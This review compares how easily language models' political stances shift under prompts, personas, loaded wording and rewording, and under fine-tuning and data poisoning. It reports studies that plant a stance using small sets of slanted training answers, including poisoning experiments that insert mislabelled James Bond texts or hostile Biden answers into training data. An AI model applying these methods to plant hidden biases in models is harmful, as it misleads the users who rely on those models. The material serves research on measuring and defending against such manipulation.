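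The existing comparisons give only hints. Llama 3.1 70B and the later Llama 3.3 70B are the same size and behave almost alike, so one round of changes by the developer had little effect. But Llama 3.1 8B moved nearly three times as far to the economic right as Qwen2.5 7B under the same label, and those two models are close in size but were trained differently. In the 2025 version of their paper, Bernardelle and colleagues suggested that Qwen's narrow range might reflect its developers' regulatory environment, which could encourage caution on political subjects. If so, Qwen's 72B model should also be cautious, but it made the largest economic shift of all seven models under the right-authoritarian label.

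## Does a model that resists one kind of prompt resist the others?

A model that resists one kind of prompt often doesn't resist others. Some models barely react to a political label but follow example answers, and others keep their stance when given a counter-argument but change it when the question is asked in another language. When researchers test the same models with several kinds of prompt, the models' ranking by susceptibility usually changes from one kind to another.

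A chat model normally receives two kinds of prompt. The system prompt contains instructions for the whole conversation, usually from the company that runs the service. The user prompt is whatever the user types. Either can contain a political stance.

### From a label to nine example answers

Bianchi tested both routes on 200 yes/no questions. Half are about economic freedom ("Should the state stop using taxes to subsidize art and entertainment?") and half are about personal freedom, for example whether all voluntary sports should be legal, however violent. A yes always favours more freedom. The main measure is the number of yes answers after a push to the left minus the number after a push to the right. It leaves out the model's default stance, so it can't show whether the model moved in both directions or only one.

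The early tests used eight open-weight models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The weakest manipulation added a sentence to the system prompt, such as an instruction to behave as a person with a left or right ideology. The user prompt then gave four non-political example questions, such as whether to take off shoes indoors, with random answers to show the format. Most models, including GPT-4.1, changed few answers, not always in a consistent direction. Only Gemma 2 2B and the two GPT-5 models shifted markedly on both axes, while Mistral 7B shifted mainly on personal freedom.

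A more detailed system prompt made little difference. It listed positions on nine topics, including vaccines, immigration, guns and healthcare, so the model no longer had to infer what "left" or "right" meant.

The next test put the political content in the user prompt. Four political questions, answered as a left-winger or right-winger would, replaced the question about shoes and the others used with it. Each topic had two opposing questions, so that neither side always answered yes. Most models now shifted substantially, mainly on the economic axis. The shifts grew as the number of examples increased from one to nine.

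These results don't establish that user prompts influence models more than system prompts do, because the two prompts also differed in form. The system prompt described a political position, while the user prompt demonstrated one through example answers. No test put the examples in the system prompt or the description in the user prompt. The random answers about shoes and other topics also came between the political instruction and the question, which may have weakened the instruction's effect.

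A model that resists one kind of prompt may still be susceptible to another. A right-authoritarian label moved Llama 3.1 8B by 4.5 points on the economic axis in Bernardelle and colleagues' study, yet the same model was among those that Bianchi's labels hardly affected. Bernardelle's prompts attached the label to a character and contained no unrelated examples.

### Inverted questions and the smallest models

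Bianchi also inverted the questions, so that "no" became the answer in favour of freedom. Most models then moved further than before, but in the wrong direction. Only Gemma 2 2B and the GPT-5 models still moved as expected.

The paper suggests that models may have met similar questionnaires in training, or may be less inhibited when a yes is the conservative answer. Recall of a published test doesn't fit well, because ChatGPT had generated a much larger set of questions from the original 20. Models may instead have reacted to a question's subject and ignored whether a yes was the left-wing or right-wing answer. If left-wing examples made a model say no to anything about taxes and subsidies, it would look left-wing on the original questions and right-wing on the inverted ones. That would explain the reversal, but not why the inverted questions produced larger shifts.

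Size doesn't separate the models that changed stance from those that didn't, although the paper concludes that small and older models have limited or unstable plasticity while newer frontier models adapt reliably. Gemma 2 2B, the second-smallest model in the study, moved more than models three or four times its size and kept its direction when the questions were inverted. GPT-4.1 behaved much like the small models when prompted with a label.

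Gemma's most probable answer often changed between the left and right prompts, but its average probability of saying yes changed much less. Many of its answers may have been close to 50%, where a drop from 52% to 48% is enough to turn a yes into a no. Its answers to the inverted questions suggest that it did respond to their content, though perhaps only weakly.

### The conflict over Llama 3.3 70B

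In the final test, Bianchi gave larger models nine political examples each and mixed original with inverted questions in six languages. The GPT-5 models moved on both the economic and social axes in every language. Most others moved little, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved at all in English. Yet in Bernardelle and colleagues' study, a right-authoritarian label had moved Llama 3.3 70B by 5.2 points on the economic axis and 6.9 on the social axis.

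Bernardelle and colleagues told the model whose views to express, whereas in Bianchi's experiment it had to infer a political outlook from nine example answers and assume that it should keep answering that way. A model could recognise the pattern and still treat the examples only as a guide to the format. Llama 3.3 70B never received Bianchi's system-prompt labels, so we can't tell from the study whether it would have followed them.

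Scoring also differed. Mixing original and inverted questions cancels any shift caused by a model saying yes or no more often. The Political Compass Test lacks this balance mainly on its social axis, so this habit is unlikely to explain the 5.2-point economic shift.

The questions may also matter. A right-authoritarian persona implies a fairly clear answer to most propositions about markets or punishment, but it is hard to infer a position on legalizing violent sports from examples about vaccines and abortion. Bianchi also used a "Turbo" version of the model from a commercial host, which may not behave exactly like the original.

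Both results can therefore be right, because Llama 3.3 70B may be susceptible to an identity it is told but resistant to one it has to infer. To test this, researchers would have to give the model the label and the nine examples separately, on the same balanced questions.

### System prompts that describe a whole outlook

System prompts had a much larger effect in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, an audit of seven commercial models by Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026). They wrote personas for four positions (economic left, economic right, social libertarian and social authoritarian) at three levels of intensity, making 12 in all. Each persona was 70 to 250 words long and addressed the model directly ("You believe..."). Each model answered 70 questions ten times under every persona and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 answers across the seven models.

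The choice of persona accounted for 88% of the variation in scores on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are high partly because they designed the personas to span the political range. The choice of model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%, and differences in how models responded to the same persona accounted for another 8.4% and 5.1%. The second pair of figures is three to seven times the first, so these models differed more in how they reacted to personas than in their average scores.

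The personas' length alone didn't cause the movement. A neutral persona of 228 words moved DeepSeek Chat v3.1 by 3.9 points on scales from 0 to 100, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four most extreme political personas. These personas may have had more effect than Bianchi's system prompts because they were fuller, because there were no unrelated examples, or because the models were newer. GPT-5 mini and nano did follow Bianchi's system prompts, which fits the explanation that newer models respond more.

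The order of the models changed even within this one route. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.6 Max moved furthest from their default positions, by an average of 33.3 points each, and DeepSeek moved least, by 24.0. Grok 4.3 came fifth with 28.8. Bućan and colleagues then used personas that combined positions on two axes, such as an economic left-winger with traditional social views, and joined each model's four average positions into a quadrilateral. On the plane formed by the economic and social axes, Grok's quadrilateral was now the largest, covering 33% of the plane, while DeepSeek's was still the smallest at 11%. The uncertainty intervals for average movement overlap widely, so Grok's rise is suggestive at most.

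A stronger prompt didn't always move a model further, either. On the economic axis, five of the seven models shifted less under the most radical left-wing persona than under the next milder one. Extreme personas also produced more similar shifts across models. The average correlation between two models' shifts across the 70 questions was 0.34 to 0.46 for mild personas and 0.66 to 0.81 for extreme ones, depending on the persona's politics. A study that uses only forceful prompts may therefore make models look more alike than they would under milder ones.

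### Arguments and changes of language

A prompt can also push a model without giving it a persona. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them regional disputes such as Kashmir, Tibet and the Aegean islands. They first asked each question directly in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. They then tried four other prompting methods and counted the issues on which the majority answer changed.

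| Model | Opposing argument | Arguments for both sides | Reversed question | Local language | Issues changed by any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 8 | 8 | – | 19 |
| o3-mini | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
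| Grok-3-mini | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Mistral changed its stance on 19 issues, the most of any model, and Grok-3-mini on five, the fewest. But how often Grok changed depended on the method. It changed only once after reading an opposing argument, but four times when the question was reversed, and only Mistral changed more often on reversed questions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek never changed when the question was reversed, but they were among the models most affected by language.

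Alali and colleagues used local languages for 18 issues. Seven of these involved two countries with different languages, and a change of stance in either language counted, so this method had more chances to succeed. Some changes clearly favored the country whose language was used. For example, GPT-4o mini sided with Greece in the dispute over the Aegean islands when prompted in Greek, and with Türkiye when prompted in Turkish. The researchers attribute this to prompts drawing more heavily on training text in the same language, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

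Mistral's high total partly reflects instability. On 11 of the 24 issues, its three answers to the direct question already differed. Some of its 14 changes after an opposing argument might have occurred without the argument. The study did not repeat the direct test, so the number is unknown.

Resistance also varied with the subject. No method changed any model's answer that Palestinians are oppressed or that the blockade of Qatar was unjustified. DeepSeek's answers supported the Chinese government's position on all five issues about China. Two of the methods changed its answer on Xinjiang, but none changed the other four.

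### Loaded words, premises and the user's politics

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of different kinds of prompt. The researchers pre-registered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, then tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Their prompts signalled a position in one of three ways, and they call a shift towards that position "ideological mimicry".

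None of the prompts told the model to adopt anyone's view. The prompts with contested terms asked about the same thing in different words. One version asked about military aid to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other about aid to "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation". The prompts with premises included a claim associated with one side, such as that immigration lowers wages. The prompts with biographies described the user, including whether the user was liberal or conservative, and then asked an ordinary survey question.

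For terms and premises, the effect is

$$F = \bar{Y}_{\text{pro}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{anti}}$$

where the two means are the model's stance, on a five-point scale, under prompts that favour opposite sides. The last column of the table is the gap between liberal and conservative users, calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

| Model | Terms, multiple choice | Terms, free text | Premises, multiple choice | Premises, free text | User's ideology |
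|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.55 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.69 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.28 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.27 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1.82 | 1.12 |
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.81 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Large | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 2.21 | 0.97 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 1.69 | – |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.26 | 1.02 | 1.47 |
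| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.18 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.79 | – |

Every effect is in the expected direction, so no model resisted any of these prompts completely. But the models' ranking changes from column to column. Qwen moved the most of any model on multiple-choice premises but the least of any open-weight model on terms. Gemini hardly moved on terms, but in free text, premises shifted its stance about as much as Llama 4 Scout's.

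Rank correlations calculated from the table show how similarly two columns order the models, from 1 for the same order to −1 for opposite orders. With ten models, a correlation must be above about 0.65 or below about −0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. For terms, the correlation between multiple choice and free text is 0.8, so sensitivity to loaded words looks like a fairly stable property of a model. The correlation between terms and premises is −0.1 in multiple choice and 0.5 in free text. For premises, the correlation between the two formats is −0.6, so the models most affected in one format tended to be the least affected in the other.

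The two premise tests probably measure different things. In multiple choice, the model rated a separate claim for each side, and a model that agreed with both counted as having moved. Topics on which open-weight models agreed with both sides' claims account for 38% of their premise effect. In free text, the premise was part of the question, for example "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A model that answers this question will describe lost jobs, whatever it would say if asked about immigration policy. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues mention both problems. Their results for contested terms are easier to interpret, because the two versions of each question differ only in those terms. Changing the terms reversed which side the open-weight models supported in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 4.2% for the closed models.

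Among the details in the user biographies, stated ideology affected the models' answers far more than race, gender, age or education. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna adapted least to the user's politics, but Luna reacted as strongly as Mistral Large to multiple-choice terms. Falcon has no result on that measure because computing resources were limited, and Gemini has none because it gave too few usable answers.

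### Rewording without a political signal

A model's answers may also change when a prompt contains no political signal. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, rewrote 239 policy statements in six ways. Four kept the meaning, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one or starting it with "It is". The other two reversed the meaning by adding "not" or using an opposite word. Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 14 billion) rated each version 30 times on a seven-point scale.

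A model flipped if it changed sides when a rewrite kept the meaning, or kept its side when a rewrite reversed the meaning. Depending on the type of rewrite, flip rates were 3.5% to 27.0% for the smaller Gemma and 0% to 19.0% for the larger, and 0% to 23.0% for the smaller Qwen and 0% to 14.3% for the larger. In the persona tests of Debevc and colleagues, the larger model of each pair generally followed the persona more closely, so in both families the larger model is more affected by personas but less affected by rewording.

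Part of that steadiness comes from neutrality. The smaller Gemma took a clear side on nearly every statement, but the larger one did so on only slightly more than half, and the flip rate leaves out any pair in which either answer was unclear. The larger model's answers also varied less overall. Rewrites that kept the meaning typically moved the smaller Gemma's answers by 0.63 to 1.23 points and the larger one's by 0.53 to 0.92. The typical difference between answers to two unrelated statements was at least 2.1 points for the smaller model and at most 1.75 for the larger. For sentences that began with "It is", both figures were about a quarter lower in the larger model, so it was no steadier relative to its own range, though it was steadier for passives.

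Huang and colleagues also used a method called activation patching to look for where in the model the changed answer forms. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the prompt. The researchers ran the original statement and saved its activations. They then ran the rewritten statement and replaced its activations at one layer with the saved ones, but only at the last position in the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. If the answer returned to the original, the saved activations were sufficient to restore the stance.

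The measure of success is

$$R = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{patched}}}{d_0}$$

where $d_0$ is the distance between the model's answers to the original and the rewritten statement, and $d_{\text{patched}}$ is the distance that remains after the replacement. Both distances cover the whole distribution over the seven options, and count how much probability would have to move and how far. A rewrite that shifted the answer by two points, followed by a patch that left half a point, would give an R of 0.75. A negative value would mean that the patch made the difference larger.

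Replacing the full output of layers from the middle of the stack onwards restored the original stance best in both model families. Each layer has one component that gathers information from other positions in the prompt (attention) and another that processes each position separately. Replacing only one component's output worked less well, and in the larger models it mostly pushed answers towards neutral. The pattern was similar whether the rewrite kept or reversed the meaning.

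A successful patch is less informative in the last layers than in the middle ones. The model computes its answer directly from the final layer's output at the patched position, so replacing that output has to restore the original answer in full. After a patch in the middle layers, later layers can still draw on the rewritten words, so the original answer may not return. Even there, a successful patch shows only that the stance is present at that point in the computation. The model may have begun to treat the two wordings differently in an earlier layer or at another position in the sentence.

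## How easily can a stance be trained into a model?

Training on a few dozen to a few hundred example answers can give a model a stance, and every model in the studies below shifted to some degree. Few studies train several models in the same way, so it is much harder to say which models shift most. The stance often spreads to subjects absent from the training text, and how far it spreads depends heavily on that text.

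### One public figure, four models

The most direct comparison between models is the LoRA experiment by Min and colleagues, who trained four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The last is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger model, R1.

All four models trained three times on the same set of 100 negative question-and-answer pairs about one public figure and 100 pairs on unrelated subjects. The unrelated pairs mixed positive and negative answers to keep the change from showing on other subjects. The trained models then answered 100 new questions about the person's career, public statements, music and fashion, and 100 control questions on other subjects. GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model that had written the training text, rated each answer from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive).

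| Model | Mean rating, public figure | Mean rating, controls | Gap | Negative answers about the figure | Positive control answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 88% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 81% | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 77% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 73% | 62% |

Min and colleagues compared these models with the original models and with models given the same training but with shuffled labels. The shuffling presumably mixed negative answers with others, since shuffling 100 negative answers among themselves would still have trained the models to answer negatively. The two controls behaved alike, and answers on other subjects changed by no more than 2 percentage points. The negative answers therefore came from the content of the training text and not from training itself.

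### How solid is the ranking?

Mistral has the largest gap and the DeepSeek model has the smallest, and Min and colleagues call the DeepSeek model the most resistant. But only half of the 0.8-point difference between their gaps comes from answers about the public figure, which average 2.0 for Mistral and 2.4 for the DeepSeek model. The other half comes from the control answers, which average 3.8 for Mistral and 3.4 for the DeepSeek model. Training hardly changed the control answers, so most of the difference in them probably existed before training.

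The gaps also don't show how far each model moved, because the paper doesn't give the models' ratings of the public figure before training. If Mistral was originally as positive about this person as about everything else, it may really have moved furthest. Llama 3.1 may have moved less than its gap suggests, because even before training its answers to a question about how the person's behaviour affected his reputation were all negative. Three of the four other models in that test disagreed with it.

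The paper tests only one target and reports no uncertainty intervals or repeat training runs with different random seeds. As a rough estimate, with 100 questions per model, each percentage of negative answers has a margin of error of about 6 to 9 points. The 15-point difference between Mistral and the DeepSeek model is probably not due to chance, but the differences of 4 to 7 points between neighbours in the ranking could easily be. This estimate leaves out any variation between training runs.

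The models' order also changes with the measure. Min and colleagues ran the trained models through an audit that flags a prompt when a model's answers to it all mean much the same thing and most other models disagree. The audit flagged every prompt about the public figure for Mistral and Llama 2, 83% of them for the DeepSeek model and 71% for Llama 3.1. Mistral is still at the top, but the DeepSeek model is no longer last. The experiment included no undistilled Qwen model, so it can't show whether distillation made a difference.

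Another test suggests that the models may have received more negative text than they needed. Min and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 on sets of the same total size, in which either a quarter or three-quarters of the pairs were negative. The public figure's mean rating was 2.20 with a quarter and 2.22 with three-quarters, so about 50 negative pairs had about the same effect as 150. They describe the larger share as the stronger implant because the gap between the figure's rating and the control ratings grew from 1.43 to 1.51, but all of that growth came from higher control ratings. If the effect also levelled off early in the other models, the main experiment can't distinguish a model that needs 20 examples from one that needs 80.

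### From one political topic to others

In 2024, *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* tested whether training a political stance on one topic into a model would shift its stance on others. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to write about 1,000 questions on each of six topics, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to every question. They removed any training question that also touched on another of the six topics, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on one topic and one side at a time.

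GPT-4 labelled the trained models' answers as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. The score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so a change from all left-leaning to all right-leaning answers would be a shift of 2. The table shows the shifts after training on guns and crime alone, calculated from the published shares.

| Topic of the test questions | Llama 2, right-leaning training | GPT-3.5, right-leaning training | Llama 2, left-leaning training | GPT-3.5, left-leaning training |
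|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns and crime | +0.92 | +1.03 | −0.92 | −0.87 |
| Economy | +0.93 | +1.58 | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Gender | +0.44 | +1.18 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.00 | +1.00 | −0.74 | −0.66 |
| Race | +0.81 | +1.46 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Science | +0.01 | +1.02 | −0.66 | −0.23 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 is more susceptible than Llama 2. GPT-3.5 moved further on all six topics after right-leaning training, but Llama 2 moved further on five of the six after left-leaning training. Those were the five on which Llama 2 had started closer to the centre, so it had more room to move left.

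The Political Compass propositions gave the same result, with Claude 3 Sonnet classifying the answers. Averaged over the six training topics, right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5 by 0.81 and Llama 2 by only 0.15, while left-leaning training moved them by 0.56 and 0.64. The models therefore differed mainly in how easily they moved right. They also differ in size, developer and fine-tuning method, so this comparison can't show why.

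Training on one topic did not always shift a model's stance on other topics in the same direction. Right-leaning training on guns did not change Llama 2's scores on immigration and science, and right-leaning training on immigration moved its answers about guns 0.2 points to the left.

The paper's template for generating answers asked for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", so the experiment measured which side a trained model took when told to take one. The shifts might be smaller in ordinary use.

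After Llama 2 was trained on only 100 left-leaning answers about gender, its answers on the economy and race were close to the left end of the scale. Training on 100 right-leaning answers also clearly affected its answers on those two topics, but had almost no effect on immigration. This asymmetry may come partly from the training text. GPT-4 classified 98% of the left-leaning answers about gender as left-leaning, but only 43% of the supposedly right-leaning ones as right-leaning and most of the rest as neutral.

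### Five positions, with and without a prompt

In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to train five political positions into models, from progressive left to conservative right, a finer division than left and right alone. Neighbouring positions often share a goal but differ in urgency. For instance, the progressive left would ban fossil fuels immediately, while the more moderate left would replace them over a decade.

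Much of the training text came from public statements by American politicians. The researchers placed the politicians on the five-point scale by the bills they had co-sponsored, and used GPT-4o to turn their statements into first-person answers. This produced about 2,100 to 6,800 question-and-answer pairs per position, far more than in the experiments above. Other training tasks included ranking statements by how well they fitted a position and filling gaps in party manifestos.

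Paschalides and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They first trained versions that leaned broadly left, right or centre, then trained these further to take the five positions. They tested each model untrained with a prompt naming the position, trained without the prompt, and trained with it. The tests included political quizzes and decisions on whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills in Congress. The paper reports that fine-tuning significantly improved how well the models expressed and distinguished the five positions, while explicit prompts brought only minor gains.

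Once training has moved a model to a position, a prompt that names the same position adds little, so this result doesn't make prompts a weak form of manipulation in general. For the untrained condition, the paper used what it describes as base models, which would have followed any prompt poorly if they had received no instruction tuning. By contrast, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B readily followed a right-authoritarian label in the experiment by Bernardelle and colleagues.

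The training prompts also told every model that it had "a strong and unwavering political ideology", without specifying which. If the test prompts did the same, the weights determined only which ideology the model expressed, not whether it had one.

### Training text that looks harmless

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, made a fairer comparison of prompting and fine-tuning by using the same examples for both. The examples were text that a company might plausibly train a model on for ordinary reasons. One dataset had 200 economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base, with right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions of the answers, all in dry academic prose. Another had 100 exchanges about musical taste, with one version favouring country music and the other hip-hop. A third had 50 pieces of workplace advice that emphasised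 diversity and inclusion.

All of this text passed automated moderation, and the economics answers were factually defensible but not neutral. The right-leaning answer on the tax base argues against taxing capital, and the left-leaning one argues for it.

Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each dataset and tested it on ten subjects outside economics, from criminal justice to cultural taste. The original GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Training on right-leaning economics lowered the average score by 0.19, training on left-leaning economics raised it by 0.17, and scores on all ten subjects shifted in the intended direction. The largest rightward shift was on criminal justice, at −0.32 (95% interval −0.42 to −0.22). Scores on control questions about hobbies and games barely changed. Training on the 50 pieces of workplace advice raised the average by 0.15, nearly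 as much as training on the 200 left-leaning economics answers.

The country-music data had a larger effect than the right-leaning economics data on OpinionsQA, a set of American survey questions that can be scored without a model as judge. Graham and colleagues calculated how closely the model's answers matched those of Democrats, minus how closely they matched those of Republicans. GPT-4.1 scored +0.047 at the start, +0.008 after training on right-leaning economics, and −0.058 after training on the exchanges in favour of country music.

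Some trained models also gave extreme answers to simple questions such as "What do you think about immigrants?" The original GPT-4.1 never did so in 160 attempts. After training on right-leaning economics answers, 28% of the model's answers were extreme, and after training on the country-music data, 51% were. The intervals are wide (7% to 48% for economics) because there were only eight questions. When the researchers rewrote the economics training answers in the usual style of a chat assistant, the share of extreme answers fell to 2%, but the shift across the ten subjects fell by only about a third. So the academic style of the text mattered as well as its politics.

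To compare fine-tuning with prompting, Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. On new economics questions, the right-leaning examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did (−0.21 compared with −0.26). On the ten other subjects, the left-leaning examples produced roughly 70% of the fine-tuned shift, but the right-leaning ones produced almost none. Fine-tuning had an advantage in this comparison because it used 200 examples and went through them four times.

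These results confirm, in a newer model, Chen and colleagues' findings that a small dataset is enough to train in a stance and that the stance spreads to other subjects. Chen and colleagues also found that Llama 2 shifted substantially even when partisan answers made up about 2% of its training text. But when Graham and colleagues mixed their economics data with an equal amount of general assistant text, the left-leaning version kept only half its effect on other subjects, and the right-leaning version had a significant effect on just two of the ten. The 2% in the earlier study amounted to 1,000 answers, five times as many as in the economics data, so the number of examples may matter more than their share.

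### Why a stance spreads

Fine-tuning a model on answers about taxes makes those answers more probable. It may also change the model's stance on other topics, although in principle it could change only what the model writes about taxes. The model first learned from text by people whose opinions tend to go together. In American politics, for example, someone who argues against taxing capital is more likely than average to favour tougher prison sentences, so knowing one opinion helps to predict the other. A model trained to predict text will pick up such patterns.

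When a model is fine-tuned on 200 answers that a free-market economist might have written, it can fit them all at once by making that kind of author more probable. The author's other opinions, including those on crime and the environment, also become more probable. Graham and colleagues describe this as inferring a latent identity from the data. They cite earlier research by Soligo and colleagues on harmful training text, which found that models learn a broad change of persona more easily than a narrow one.

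Some of the results look more like the model adopting the outlook of a type of author than a simple shift left or right. One version of GPT-4.1, trained on a snobbish professor's views of classical music, gave right-leaning answers about transgender people but left-leaning ones about the environment. The model trained on right-leaning economics engaged with claims about race and intelligence when they were phrased in academic language, but resisted conspiracy theories. These are the researchers' impressions from reading outputs. They did not test whether a single identity inside the model produces the effect, which they leave to future work.

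Part of the spread may come from something much shallower, an association between words. Models trained on right-leaning text became slightly more likely to choose the literal right, clockwise or starboard when asked about physical directions, and those trained on left-leaning text moved the other way. Word association seems a more likely explanation than an economist's outlook, which has no obvious bearing on physical directions.

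Fine-tuning could also produce extreme answers by weakening a model's safety training, whatever the politics of the text. Some evidence supports this. On 85 prompts about controversial right-wing views, many of which pushed for an extreme answer, the original GPT-4.1 scored 0.09 for extremity on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on balanced economics text raised the score to 0.28, the same as fine-tuning on right-leaning economics text. However, the model trained on balanced text gave no extreme answers to the eight simple questions. Weaker safety training also can't explain why left-leaning and right-leaning data moved the model's answers on the ten other subjects in opposite directions.

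The same account helps explain why the negative stance in Min and colleagues' experiment didn't spread. Disliking one celebrity is weak evidence about a person's other opinions. Half of the training text also consisted of mixed answers on other subjects, which a generally negative author would have been unlikely to write. But the control questions were on unrelated subjects, so the experiment might have missed it if the models had also become more negative about similar celebrities.

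### GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3

Graham and colleagues repeated their experiments on the open-weight Gemma 3 12B, using LoRA. In the table, the columns for written answers show the average change in a score that runs from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The other columns show how often the trained model picked the left-leaning option when forced to choose between two.

| Training text | GPT-4.1, written answers | Gemma 3 12B, written answers | GPT-4.1, left-leaning choices | Gemma 3 12B, left-leaning choices |
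|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 39% |
| Right-leaning economics | −0.19 | −0.04 | 23% | 21% |
| Balanced economics | −0.05 | −0.06 | 60% | 32% |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.17 | +0.09 | 84% | 46% |
| Workplace advice | +0.15 | +0.05 | – | 46% |

Training moved Gemma's written answers much less than GPT-4.1's. Gemma's answers moved slightly further right after training on balanced economics text than on right-leaning economics text, so the right-leaning text had no rightward effect relative to the balanced text. The left-leaning text still had a clear leftward effect by the same comparison. In forced choices, however, the right-leaning version of Gemma picked the left-leaning option 11 percentage points less often than the balanced version, and the left-leaning version picked it 13 points more often. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding differences were 37 and 24 points.

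Gemma's training was lighter than GPT-4.1's, so it is too early to call Gemma more resistant. GPT-4.1 went through the economics data four times, one example at a time, for a total of 800 weight updates. Gemma went through it eight times in batches of 16, for about 100 updates. Gemma's written answers shifted further when Graham and colleagues trained it for longer or gave LoRA more parameters to adjust. Doubling LoRA's size nearly doubled the rightward shift, from −0.020 to −0.039, and increased the leftward shift from +0.060 to +0.087. A fair comparison would train both models until their answers stopped shifting and record how many examples each needed.

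## Are larger models easier to change by fine-tuning?

Larger models usually shift further than smaller ones after training on the same altered examples. But for political stances, the average effect of size is small, and in one model family the larger models appear to shift less. The evidence is inconclusive on whether a trained-in stance lasts longer in a larger model.

Most of this evidence comes from studies of data poisoning, in which someone adds a few altered examples to a model's training data to change its behaviour. These studies train models of several sizes from one family in the same way, so they isolate the effect of size better than a comparison between GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 12B can.

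### The first experiments

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, trained Tk-Instruct, an early instruction-following model, at sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Their ten training datasets, of about 500 examples each, taught the model to judge whether a text was positive or negative, or whether it was toxic. They then added 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond and were labeled positive.

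The trained models then classified negative texts about James Bond from 13 other datasets. The 3-billion-parameter model labelled nearly all of them positive, more than twice as many as the 770-million-parameter model. The 11-billion-parameter model labelled about as many positive as the 3-billion one, but there was almost no room for an increase. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach a given error rate.

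The effect was weaker when the added examples were positive texts with correct labels, but the error rate still rose with model size, from 24.8% at 770 million parameters to 55.6% at 3 billion.

These tests measured how a model classifies other people's text about a name, so they are only indirect evidence about the stance it would express in its own answers. In a second experiment in the same paper, the effect of model size was reversed. The altered examples taught the models to give useless output on any task that mentioned a chosen phrase, and average scores on such tasks fell by 36.9 points in the smallest model and 25.0 in the largest.

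### Twenty-four models and one politician

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) criticised the earlier work for testing only three sizes of one model and reporting no error bars. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight families: Yi 1.5, the first two generations of Gemma, two versions of Qwen (1.5 and 2) and three of Llama (2, 3 and 3.1). All the models had already gone through safety training.

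One of the three datasets is meant to teach the model a political stance. It represents a company that wants a politically balanced model but collects news that favours one side on some issues. The dataset has 5,000 examples, nearly all of them ordinary passages from books. The other 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) are hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, which Claude 3 wrote in the style of a Fox News presenter. A version without these answers served as a control.

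After each of five passes through the data, the models answered 50 new questions about Biden. GPT-4o mini rated the answers, and the ratings gave a score from −1 (most favourable to Biden) to 1 (most hostile). Bowen and colleagues subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning, which makes their measure a signed shift. They then fitted a regression that can be written as

$$\text{shift} = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N$$

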